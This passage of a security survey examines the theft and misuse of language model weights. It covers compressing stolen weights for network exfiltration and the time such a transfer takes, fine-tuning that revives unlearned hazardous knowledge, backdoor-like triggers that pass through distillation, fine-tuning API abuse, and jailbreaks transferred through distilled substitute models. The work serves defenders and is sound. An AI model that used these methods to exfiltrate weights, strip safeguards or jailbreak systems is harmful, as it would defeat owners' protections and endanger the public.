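A thief who breaks into a server over the network still has to transfer the weights out, and a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) examines how far a thief could shrink the file first. Developers often compress models by a factor of two or four, but their compressed models have to run quickly. A thief can compress the weights further, even if this badly damages the copy, and repair it later by retraining it on public text.

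The compression method divides each layer's weights into small groups and replaces each group with the nearest entry in a shared list of typical groups. The file then stores only each entry's position in the list, plus some corrections. The compression is lossy, so nobody can restore the exact original weights from the file.

Brown and colleagues tested this on two open-weight models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B. They retrained the smaller model on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the amount used for its original training, and the larger one on only 50 million. As controls, they retrained models with random weights in the same way. They also tested AQLM, a leading compression method designed for running models efficiently.

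The table shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores about 25%. The last column gives the loss on web text, where lower is better. The paper labels its smallest files "low compression", so bits per parameter are a safer guide to how compressed a file is than the labels.

| Model | Bits per parameter | MMLU | MMLU with AQLM | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
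| Qwen2-1.5B, original | 16 | 56.5 | – | 3.28 |
| Compressed, retrained | 2.03 | 55.5 | 50.7 | 3.33 |
| Compressed, retrained | 1.15 | 54.9 | 23.5 | 3.69 |
| Compressed, retrained | 0.58 | 48.4 | 24.1 | 4.27 |
| Random weights, retrained | – | 25.6 | – | 6.07 |
| Qwen2-7B, original | 16 | 70.5 | – | 2.55 |
| Compressed, retrained | 3.01 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 2.81 |
| Compressed, retrained | 2.26 | 61.2 | 60.3 | 3.16 |
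| Compressed, retrained | 1.5 | 48.5 | 34.0 | 3.22 |
| Random weights, retrained | – | 27.4 | – | 6.00 |

At 1.15 bits per parameter, the smaller model lost only 1.6 points on MMLU. The model with random weights still scored at chance after the same retraining, so the copy's knowledge must have come from the stolen weights. A thief who wants a working model therefore doesn't need a bit-exact copy, and can tolerate errors much larger than the billionth or less by which cryptanalysts judge their recoveries.

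The paper calls this 16-fold compression, though going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. The MMLU score also understates the damage, since the rise in loss from 3.28 to 3.69 means perplexity grew by about half. Brown and colleagues measured accuracy, not fidelity, so we don't know how often the repaired copy agrees with the original.

The results for the larger model are less alarming. At about 1.5 bits, its score fell from 70.5 to 48.5, which erased almost half of its lead over guessing. On MMLU, the new method was less than a point ahead of AQLM at 2.26 bits and a tenth of a point behind at 3.01 bits. The larger model got only a twentieth as much retraining, which may explain the difference, but no test in the paper settles this.

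Brown and colleagues also suggest that a thief could compress the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to 0.1 bits per parameter, a 160-fold reduction. They based this figure only on weight error, the average squared difference between the original and compressed weights, and did not run full evaluations of the compressed model. A small weight error doesn't show that a model works. If a model's weights were typically about 0.01, replacing all of them with zero would give a squared error of only 0.0001 but destroy the model. The 160-fold figure is therefore a hypothesis about large models, unlike the 14-fold result, which comes from a working copy of a small model.

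### How long the transfer takes

To see what compression means for a defender, Brown and colleagues estimated how long an intruder would need to send a model out of a data center. They assumed that the intruder had already reached the unencrypted weights but could not carry them out on a drive. The weights would have to leave over the network, within the traffic that the service sends to its users. The time in days is

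T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

where M is the size of the model in bits, c is the fraction of that size left after compression, E is the number of bits the service sends each user per day, N is the number of user accounts the attacker controls, and s is the share of those accounts' traffic that can carry stolen data.

The example is a model with 1.8 trillion parameters of 16 bits each, so M is 2.88 × 10¹³. Each user receives ten pages of text a day, or 240,000 bits. The attacker controls 200,000 accounts and can use a tenth of their traffic. Without compression,

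T = 2.88 × 10¹³ / (240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1) = 6,000 days

which is more than 16 years. At 1/32 of the original size, the transfer takes about 188 days.

The paper also assumes a 0.1% chance each day that the owner notices. The chance of finishing a theft lasting T days undetected is then 0.999^T, which is about 0.25% for the uncompressed model and 83% for the compressed one.

Services that send images, voice or video give an intruder far more traffic to work with. With the paper's other assumptions unchanged, the formula gives these times:

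| Daily output per user | Uncompressed | At 1/32 size |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Also 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| Also 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and some of the assumptions favor the attacker. A 1/32 reduction leaves half a bit per parameter, slightly less than the 0.58 bits at which the small Qwen model dropped to 48.4. At 1.15 bits, where the copy was much better, the text-only transfer would take 431 days. The assumed number of accounts is also very high. Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts across the three distillation campaigns it described, and with that many, sending out the 1/32-size file as text would take more than four years.

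The formula also treats the daily chance of detection as fixed, although moving more data should make an intruder easier to notice. It leaves out the computation needed to compress the weights on the victim's servers, which the victim might also detect.

Other assumptions may be too reassuring. Ten pages a day was a reasonable guess for a chatbot user in 2024, but an AI agent that writes code all day produces much more text. If each account received ten times as much output, the transfer would take a tenth of the time.

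### What this means for upload limits

An upload limit caps how much data can leave the servers that hold the weights. The owner sets it close to what honest customers need and can compress the model's answers to lower it further. RAND includes hardware-enforced limits in SL4, but its experts disagreed heatedly about them. Some considered them extremely useful and only a minor inconvenience, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate use.

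Compression weakens the case for relying on a cap alone. An owner who set the cap so that stealing the full-size file would take 6,000 days would need a cap 32 times tighter to delay theft of the compressed file for as long. The owner can tighten the cap only so far, because it must still leave enough capacity for legitimate users.

That floor is high by the paper's own figures. The paper assumes 100 million daily users, who together receive about 3 terabytes of text a day. The full-size model is 3.6 terabytes, or about 113 gigabytes when compressed to 1/32 of that size. A cap set exactly at customer demand would therefore let through enough data for about 27 compressed copies a day. The theft takes months in the example only because the attacker controls 0.2% of the accounts and can use a tenth of their traffic.

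So an owner has to combine the cap with measures that keep those two shares small. Catching fake accounts reduces N. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking the model's outputs for signs of smuggled data, which would reduce s. In the formula, cutting either one tenfold delays the thief as much as tightening the cap tenfold, without slowing service to honest customers.

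Brown and colleagues also recommend separating the language model's servers from the systems that generate images and audio. If the servers holding the weights can send out only text, the text row of the table applies even when customers receive video. Transferring the weights out could then take months instead of minutes.

### Changing the weights to deter theft

Brown and colleagues tested three defenses that alter the weights. The first fine-tuned a model to make its weights harder to compress, by penalizing correlations between the rows of each matrix. This made the compressed file only 3–10% larger, and even a 10% increase would lengthen the 188-day transfer by less than three weeks.

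The second defense uses weight symmetries. The owner regularly replaces the query and key matrices with equivalent ones, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. But the product of the two matrices never changes, and an attacker can use it to bring the pieces into a common form. In a test on one layer, a few dozen training steps were then enough to get useful weights. Repairing every layer at once was much harder, so the defense might still make theft somewhat more difficult. Adding noise to the weights raised the attacker's reconstruction error by nearly 50% and lowered the MMLU score by 6%, but Brown and colleagues expected a sophisticated attacker to filter out such noise.

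The third defense, a forensic watermark, helps trace a stolen model but doesn't prevent theft. The owner makes small changes to selected weights in a copy of the model to encode when and where that copy was in use. If it later turns up elsewhere, anyone who knows which weights to check can read the message and work out which server the copy came from. Marking one layer took a tenth of a second, and Brown and colleagues could still read the full 128-bit message after fine-tuning the model on 1.2 million tokens. They considered this the most attractive of the three defenses because it takes little computation and is effective.

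That test was much gentler than the theft they describe. They repaired the small Qwen model after compression had replaced nearly all its original numbers, and the repair used a billion tokens, more than 800 times as many as the test. The paper doesn't report testing whether the watermark survives that process or a deliberate attempt to remove it. An owner can reasonably use watermarks to trace a careless leak like Mistral's, but there is little evidence yet that a watermark would identify a copy that a thief had compressed and retrained.

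## Further training: what the parameters hold that outputs do not show

If a thief compresses a stolen model and then repairs it by training on public text, it answers questions nearly as well as the original. Someone who can query the original enough times might get a similar result by distillation, without breaking in. The two copies can still respond differently to further training, because fine-tuning updates a model's parameters using the gradient, which depends on the parameters themselves and not only on the outputs.

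The rescaled networks described earlier were a mild case of parameters differing in ways the outputs don't show, and an attacker could correct the difference by rebalancing the weights. The problem is more serious when a developer has suppressed an ability, because the parameters behind it may remain without visibly affecting the outputs.

### A suppressed unit and an untrained one

Take the earlier network with one hidden unit, 2 × max(0, 3x − 6), and suppose its owner suppresses it by setting the output weight to 0. Next to it, put a network that never had the ability, with small arbitrary input weights:

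suppressed: output = 0 × max(0, 3x − 6)

untrained: output = 0 × max(0, 0.1x + 0.1)

Both networks output 0 for every x, so they are functionally equivalent and no query can tell them apart. Now fine-tune each on a single example, the input 5 with the correct output 18. The step for the output weight is the step size times the error times the unit's activation. The activation is 9 in the suppressed network and 0.6 in the untrained one. With a step size of 0.01, the output weights become

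suppressed: 0.01 × 18 × 9 = 1.62

untrained: 0.01 × 18 × 0.6 = 0.108

The other parameters do not change in this first step, because their gradients are multiplied by an output weight of 0. After the step, the suppressed network outputs 14.58 for x = 5, and the untrained one outputs 0.06. The suppressed network has also regained 81% of the old output on inputs that were not in the training example. For x = 3, for example, it gives 4.86, compared with 6 originally.

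Rescaling cannot turn the untrained network into the suppressed one. Even a perfect cryptanalytic attack could not recover the 3 and the −6, because any other values in their place would give the same outputs. These numbers can matter a great deal to an attacker who wants to train the model, though not to one who only wants to run it.

### Removing Korean from a bilingual model

"Unlearning" is training that aims to remove an ability from a model, and "relearning" is a short fine-tuning run that brings the ability back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether matching outputs is enough to remove an ability. They trained a language model with 100 million parameters on about a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and treated Korean as the ability to remove. They also trained a model of the same design on the English alone, and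 called it the oracle because it shows what perfect removal would look like.

Lee and colleagues then used the oracle as the teacher for two students of the same design, the bilingual model and a model with random weights. They trained both students to match the oracle's output probabilities on English and Korean text until the KL divergence was close to zero, which meant that the three models' outputs were nearly the same.

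Next they fine-tuned all three models on Korean for 500 steps. This took about 8 million tokens, less than 1% of the Korean in the bilingual model's original training. They tried ten learning rates (the size of each training step) and, at every check, used the result from the rate that had recovered the most Korean. The formerly bilingual student relearned Korean fast. The student with random starting weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle, which had never been trained on Korean. The gap appeared at every learning rate.

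Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in arithmetic. They removed multiplication and division from models with 300 million parameters and kept addition and subtraction.

A real owner has no oracle to imitate, so Lee and colleagues repeated the test with three practical unlearning methods. One of them trains the model to give every token the same probability on Korean text. After 100 steps, the model's loss on Korean had risen from 3.47 to 12.38, close to the loss from guessing evenly among the roughly 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Its loss on English barely changed, from 4.94 to 4.99. Judged by its outputs, the model had lost its Korean, but a little fine-tuning restored it.

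Distilling the unlearned model into a student with random weights made relearning much slower. In some cases the student relearned almost as slowly as a model trained without the removed material. Distillation helped least in arithmetic after unlearning with a method called RMU, which had reduced accuracy on the kept skills, addition and subtraction, to 62% and left 6.8% accuracy on the removed ones.

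Training a student from random weights takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried a compromise called UNDO. It shrinks the unlearned model's weights, adds random noise, and repairs the damage by distilling from the undamaged version. More damage slowed relearning but took more computation to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% as much computation.

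On Gemma-2-2B, a public model with about 2 billion parameters, the gains were less clear. UNDO slowed relearning, but the model scored 4.88% lower on the general-knowledge test MMLU, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as its original training did.

These experiments suggest that an attacker who wants a suppressed ability is better off with the real weights than with a behavioral copy. But the experiments are small, and the removed ability made up half of the language model's training data, so it may have left an unusually strong trace in the weights.

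Like UNDO, the compressed theft described earlier damages the weights and then repairs them, since the thief compresses the model to one bit per parameter and then retrains it. This might destroy some suppressed abilities. Brown and colleagues tested their compressed models on general knowledge, which nobody had suppressed, so their results don't show whether it does.

### How quickly larger models relearn

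Most tests on larger models use WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark that uses harmless questions as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. Guessing scores 25%. In *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), unlearning cut the biology score of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, from 64.8% to 38.9%. Fine-tuning raised it back to 61.0% after 25 steps and to 64.5% after 100.

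The paper's own unlearning method slowed the recovery. After 100 steps, the model scored 58.4%, which the paper describes as "substantially suppressed", but its lead over guessing was still 84% of the original model's.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports a stronger defense. NPO, a standard unlearning method, lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score to 26%, about the level of guessing, but relearning from 60 samples raised it to 63%. With the paper's added protection, the score after the same attack was 36%. The defense may still fail against an attacker who uses more samples.

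Some of the recovered score in these tests could be new learning, because the fine-tuning data covered the removed subject. But the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a case where fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities of a model treated with RMU. Ten examples on other subjects can't teach a model biology, so the knowledge must still have been in the parameters. The survey reports the conclusion that unlearning, like ordinary safety training, mostly hides knowledge without removing it.

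Training a model to refuse requests has the same weakness, since the model keeps the knowledge needed to answer them. Developers have built safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning, but *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) finds that safeguards that leave this knowledge intact can fail against attacks that need no gradients. It recommends testing such a safeguard against both gradient-based and gradient-free attacks before relying on it.

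### Leaving the material out of the training data

Further training can recover less if the parameters never acquired the knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* on models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list drawn from biothreat-related papers, which was about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A second version used a small classifier to keep harmless documents in the later stage that the term list would have removed. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. Neither version noticeably harmed the models' unrelated abilities.

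O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text. The filtered models resisted this substantially better than models protected after training. According to the paper, earlier safeguards had consistently failed within several hundred steps.

The researchers also fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia text. This quickly disabled circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, but it didn't raise the filtered models' scores. Lee and colleagues' oracle is a smaller-scale version of the filtered models, and in both papers a model trained without the material was slow to learn it.

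The filtered models resisted a fairly small attack. Each run took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, which many attackers could afford, and used 300 million tokens, about 0.05% as many as the models' original training. A determined group could train for far longer. The unfiltered model was also weak, since the team stopped training it once it reached about 50% on the biology benchmark, so the experiment doesn't show how well filtering would work on a frontier model that can deduce the missing facts.

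Filtering has a clearer gap, which is that filtered models can still use information supplied in the prompt. They did this well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking fixed this, but no combination of defenses held up when the models were both fine-tuned and given such passages. The researchers point out that a person who can search for these passages could often read them without the model's help.

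How much a thief gains from the real weights therefore depends on how the owner limited the model. If the owner suppressed an ability after training, it is still in the stolen weights. Filtering the training data leaves much less of the ability there, but the owner has to decide what to exclude before training begins.

### Traits that pass through unrelated outputs

Lee and colleagues' result suggests that a copy won't pick up a property that doesn't show in the original's outputs. Subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered and named in 2025, complicates this.

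Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The experimenter tells a teacher model that it loves an animal, such as cats, and has it continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removes anything that isn't a number. The experimenter then fine-tunes a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the lists and asks for its favorite animal. The student often names the teacher's favorite, although the lists never mention animals.

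Cloud and colleagues' explanation starts from the fact that teacher and student began with the same parameters. Suppose fine-tuning has moved the teacher a small distance d from there. On an unrelated input its outputs change by about J d, where J lists the slope of every output with respect to every parameter. A student at the original starting point that takes one gradient step to match those outputs moves by

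s = η Jᵀ J d

where η is the step size. The dot product of the two movements shows whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction:

d · s = η |J d|²

A squared length can't be negative, so if the unrelated outputs changed at all, the student's step points partly toward the teacher's whole change, including the part responsible for the animal.

In the small network with parameters 3, −6 and 2, suppose the teacher's output weight has risen to 2.1, so that for x = 5 the teacher outputs 18.9 instead of 18. With a step size of 0.01, training on this output changes the student's parameters by 0.01 × 0.9 × (10, 2, 9), which is (0.09, 0.018, 0.081). The student's output weight moves most of the way to 2.1, but its other two parameters also change, although the teacher's did not.

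The guarantee does not hold for a student with different starting parameters, because its J is different. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that even when the starting parameters are shared, the proof covers only the first step near the starting point, so a long training run can drift in other directions.

Researchers disagree about how much this transfer depends on the teacher and student starting from the same parameters. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they must. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trace the effect to a single direction in the model's activations. Removing that direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all of the transfer. Different models represent the same idea in different directions, which would explain why training one model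 on another's number lists transfers so little.

The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. With the same system prompt as in training, the trained model mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before training. Without a system prompt, the figure fell to 12.9%. In their tests, the effect vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights instead of training a LoRA adapter.

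Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer in cases that these accounts rule out, including full fine-tuning and pairs of models with different starting weights, training data or architecture. The table gives their results for number lists from small Pythia models. They ran each pairing many times with different settings. The middle column shows how often the student preferred the animal more than every control student did, and the last column shows the median gain in those runs, in percentage points.

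| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

A student can pick up a teacher's trait without starting from the same model, but a shared starting model makes a very large difference when the student learns only from sampled text. It seems to matter less when the student can see the teacher's full probabilities. Tang and colleagues had students write their own text and learn from the teacher's probability for every possible next token. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, and pairs built from the same model had no consistent advantage.

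Attackers who copy a commercial chatbot usually get only sampled text and don't have the target's starting weights. But an attacker whose target is a fine-tuned version of a public model has those weights, or something close to them, and could learn more from the target's outputs than an attacker without them.

### Which hidden properties survive

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, tested whether students inherit two properties of more practical interest than a fondness for owls. They trained some teachers on questions from a benchmark, and others to refuse any request containing a secret trigger. They then distilled each teacher into students from the same model family, using either number lists or answers to ordinary questions. In each case, the students learned from either sampled text or the teacher's logits.

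The results in the table are averages over four students. GPQA and ARC-Challenge are science tests, and the gains are in percentage points. The last column shows results for the trigger that transferred best. The teachers refused 99–100% of requests containing it, and the students refused 0.75% before distillation.

| What the student was trained to match | GPQA gain | ARC-Challenge gain | Triggered refusals |
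|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled number lists | 3.17 | 2.35 | 1.1% |
| Sampled ordinary answers | 4.81 | 3.16 | 1.1% |
| Logits on number lists | 1.9 | 1.92 | 5.0% |
| Logits on ordinary answers | 4.81 | 2.50 | 57.5% |

Some benchmark knowledge seems to pass even through lists of numbers, but the GPQA evidence is weak. Mansurov and colleagues distilled one small student through number lists from a benchmark-trained teacher and, for comparison, from a teacher with no benchmark training. Its GPQA score rose by 3.54 points with the first teacher and 2.02 with the second. That difference is three of the test's 198 questions, and most of the experiments used a single training run. The ARC-Challenge evidence is stronger, since the same student gained 6.31 points with the benchmark-trained teacher and lost 2.56 with the other.

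The trigger more closely resembles a suppressed ability, because neither shows up in ordinary use. Students trained on sampled text almost never learned the trigger, but students trained on logits from ordinary questions often did, and one refused 85.5% of the triggered requests. Exposing logits can therefore leak conditional behavior that the copier never asked about, as well as make the copy more accurate.

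This seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' results, in which students matched full probabilities but didn't learn Korean. The likely reason is that the students had different amounts to learn. A pretrained model can already refuse, so it only has to learn when to, whereas a student with random weights would have had to learn an entire language from a teacher whose outputs contained almost none of it. The best trigger was also made of words chosen because they were common in the distillation text ("name", "difference" and "many"). Averaged over all four triggers, the rate was 31%.

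### Getting the ability from somewhere else

An attacker may not need to get the suppressed ability from this particular model. Anyone with a billion tokens of Korean text can teach the language to a distilled copy, as Lee and colleagues taught it to the original. Copiers also rarely start from random weights, and the open-weight model they start from may already have the ability that the target's owner suppressed. Having the real weights reduces the data and computation an attacker needs, by a lot when training material is scarce but hardly at all when public models already have the ability.

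OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025) suggests how much training can improve a weaker public model. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It trained the biology version with web browsing and the cybersecurity version on hacking competitions. The fine-tuned models still fell short of o3, one of OpenAI's closed models at the time. OpenAI had an interest in this finding because it wanted to release gpt-oss, and both gpt-oss and o3 are now well behind the frontier. But the comparison fits the view that fine-tuning builds mostly on what a model can already do, which makes a stronger model's weights more useful to an attacker than further training of a weaker model.

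An attacker can also leave refusals out of the distillation data, so the copy may have no safeguards to remove. This works well for abilities that the target shows openly, such as coding, but less well for those it withholds, because the attacker must first get around the refusals to collect any answers. An attacker who doesn't would have a generally capable model without the withheld knowledge and would have to supply that knowledge from elsewhere. O'Brien and colleagues' test with supplied passages suggests that doing so can be enough when the right documents are available.

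An attacker has the strongest reason to steal weights when the owner suppressed an ability after training, the material for teaching it is hard to find, and no public model already has the ability.

### Fine-tuning through the owner's interface

When a developer sells fine-tuning as a service, the training runs on the real parameters and can revive abilities that they still hold but the model's outputs do not show. An attacker who wants to train the model further can therefore use the service instead of obtaining the parameters.

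Owners can screen the uploaded data, but that is difficult. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* that harmless-looking data can introduce harmful behavior. In tests on OpenAI's interface, such data could get past the detection systems. Cloud and colleagues ran many of their subliminal learning experiments through the same interface, which let them train a student from the teacher's starting weights without seeing any parameters. The training data were lists of numbers, so screening for harmful text would not have caught them.

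An owner who keeps the weights can also change the model after further training. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found that none of the unlearning methods it tested withstood fine-tuning. But adding the original unlearning update to the fine-tuned model lowered its hazardous-knowledge score again, even when the fine-tuning had used the removed material. A provider could do this with little computation after every customer's fine-tuning job, before the customer can use the result, but a thief with a copy of the weights would skip this step.

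The interface also limits which models an attacker can train. A customer in a May 2026 discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, listed only GPT-4.1 variants as available for ordinary fine-tuning and only o4-mini for reinforcement learning. These models were all well behind the company's best by then.

OpenAI is ending even this access. It closed self-serve fine-tuning to new organizations on May 7, 2026, and on July 2 to organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini will shut down on January 14, along with every version customers have fine-tuned from them.

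## Attacks computed from gradients: the real weights against a substitute model

A gradient attack uses a model's gradients to find an input that makes the model fail, whereas fine-tuning uses them to change the model's parameters. A thief who only wants forbidden answers from a stolen model has little need for such an attack, because a short training run can remove the model's refusals. Gradient attacks matter more when someone else runs the target, such as a website's image filter or an assistant that reads email from strangers.

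### What the gradient saves an attacker

The two-unit network from the discussion of cryptanalysis outputs 20 at (3, 2), where its input gradient is (7, −1). Suppose an attacker wants to lower the output as far as possible without changing either input by more than 0.1. The signs of the gradient show that the attacker should lower x₁ and raise x₂, each by the full 0.1. At (2.9, 2.1) the output is 19.2.

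With only black-box access, the attacker could measure the two slopes by nudging each input in turn and querying the network again. But a typical image classifier takes about 150,000 numbers as input, so this method would need about 150,000 queries per step. With the weights, the attacker can compute all the slopes in one pass through the network and back.

The number of inputs also helps explain why changes too small to notice can fool a classifier. If each of the 150,000 numbers has a slope of 0.001, moving each one by 0.01 in the right direction shifts the score by 1.5.

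Text is harder to attack because there are no values between one token and the next. An attacker can compute gradients for the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, but then has to return to real tokens, and the gradient is a poor guide to the effect of that jump. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that one well-known method takes 500 steps, with 512 queries to the model at each step, to find a string of 20 tokens. Those 256,000 queries take only processing time on the attacker's own computers, but they would be expensive and easy to notice if sent to a commercial service.

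### How an attack carries over to another model

An attacker without the target's weights can compute an adversarial input on a substitute model and then try it on the target. If it works on both, the attack has transferred. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2017) helped establish this approach, using images of handwritten digits and German traffic signs. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) lists that work as one of the few such experiments in which the substitute and the target did not share training data, though they did share labels.

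Stronger attacks on the substitute transfer more often. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), the transfer rate between image classifiers rose steadily to nearly 100% as the attack made the substitute more confident in its wrong answer. Protecting the target with a defense called defensive distillation only raised the confidence needed.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains which attacks should transfer. If two networks compute the same function, any input that fools one also fools the other, so a functionally equivalent copy is as good as the real weights for finding such inputs.

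This doesn't hold for an attack that changes a network's activations directly. Suppose the second network's activations are a random rotation of the first's. The same change then has an effect on the second network that is equally likely to help or hurt the attacker, and its average size, as a share of the original effect, is about

√(2 / πH)

where H is the number of activations. For H = 4,096 this is 1.2%.

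Outsiders can rarely write to a model's activations, but Gupta and colleagues argue that sending a chatbot an image comes close to doing so. Two 2024 studies found that image jailbreaks (images that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse) did not transfer between vision-language models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a later version of the work by Gupta and colleagues, attributes this to the component that converts images into vectors, which differs from model to model. Text, by contrast, enters through a shared, discrete vocabulary.

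Gupta and colleagues computed text attacks on two vision-language models at a time and tried them on 14 others. The success rate of a single attack ranged from 0 to 100%, depending on the target model. Models built on the same language model as the substitutes tended to be more vulnerable.

### Making a substitute more like the target

An attacker can use distillation to make a substitute model more like its target. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested this in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, after measuring how well jailbreaks transferred between models not modified for the study.

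The study used 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Combining 33 known jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests gave 10,329 inputs. Each model answered every input ten times, for a total of about two million answers. Another language model scored each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request).

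An input's "strength" against a model is the average of its ten scores, and its "success" is the highest. An input that scores 0.9 once and 0 nine times has a strength of 0.09 and a success of 0.9. The distinction matters because answers vary widely. For nearly one input in five, the ten scores ranged from 0 to 1.

Angell and colleagues measured the similarity of two models with 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they recorded each model's hidden vector four fifths of the way through its layers and found the 100 other prompts with the closest vectors. Similarity is the number of pairs of a prompt and its neighbor that both models share, divided by the number that appear in at least one model. If two models share 50 of the 100 neighbors for every prompt, the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. This measure works even when the models have different widths, but it requires access to the hidden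 vectors of both.

The 20 models form 380 pairs of a source and a target, counting each direction of attack separately. For each pair, Angell and colleagues calculated how well an input's strength on the source predicted its success on the target. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that an input that succeeded on the target had a higher strength on the source than one that failed. AUROC was never low for very similar models, but it varied widely for less similar ones. The relationship between similarity and AUROC was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

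A high AUROC means that an attacker can tell which inputs are most likely to transfer, even if few do. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, the version of the work presented at the ICLR conference, reports that attacks that give the model a persona transfer far more often than attacks that encode the request in a cipher.

#### The distillation experiment

Angell and colleagues then distilled three targets into substitutes from other families: Llama 3.1 8B into Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 7B into Llama 3.2 3B, and Gemma 2 27B into Qwen2.5 14B. They trained each substitute on the target's answers to about 52,000 harmless prompts. They also included the substitute's own refusals, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. The targets never received a harmful request during this training.

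Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 for the largest pair, so the models went from sharing about 44 of every 100 neighbors to sharing about 59. The other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. Distilling one model into another of the same family had almost no effect on their similarity.

Transfer from substitute to target also improved in all three pairs. The gains were small for the fixed set of jailbreaks. In a February talk, Angell (2026) described the relative gain for inputs computed from the substitute's own gradients as marginal for the smallest models, "almost like a 50% increase" as the models got larger, and more than that for the largest.

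For this use, a behavioral copy recovers part of the value of the weights. The size of that part is unknown because Angell and colleagues compared attacks computed from each distilled substitute with attacks from its undistilled version, not with attacks computed from the target's own weights. They also used the best checkpoint from each distillation run, which may overstate the gain, and tested only one kind of gradient attack.

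The evidence that distillation increases transfer is stronger than the evidence that greater similarity causes the increase. Distillation changes many things at once, and the rise in transfer did not closely follow the rise in similarity. At the talk, a listener pointed out that a model would respond to harmless prompts nearly the same way before and after refusal training, but very differently to harmful ones. Angell replied that because harmless prompts are a weaker measure of similarity, finding a correlation with them is more convincing.

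A distilled substitute can also pick up a target's resistance to a jailbreak. One well-known role-play jailbreak worked very well on Qwen2.5 7B but not on Llama 3.1 8B. After distillation from the Llama model, the Qwen model began to refuse it. Angell cautioned against broad conclusions from this single case, but the result suggests that a distilled substitute may help an attacker predict which inputs will fail.

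Owners will find this kind of distillation hard to detect. It uses 52,000 prompts, about a third of the number of exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, the smallest of the three campaigns Anthropic described, and the prompts would not trigger a filter for harmful requests. Angell and colleagues recommend classifiers separate from the model, which an owner can inspect and upgrade without retraining the model.

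### A proof for image classifiers

An attacker who wants to change the label a model gives one image needs a substitute to resemble that model only near the image. *Contract And Conquer* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, an attack using such a substitute must succeed within a fixed number of rounds.

In each round, the method trains a small substitute model on the target's labels and computes an altered image that fools the substitute. If the image doesn't also fool the target, the method adds it to the training data with the target's label and searches a smaller region around it in the next round.

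The proof assumes that the substitute agrees with the target on every training image by a margin of at least ε, and that its scores change no faster than a rate γ. The substitute must then be right about every image within a distance ε/γ of the last failed attempt. The search region starts with radius δ and shrinks by at least a factor t each round, so after n rounds it lies entirely within that safe distance if

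δ × tⁿ < ε / γ

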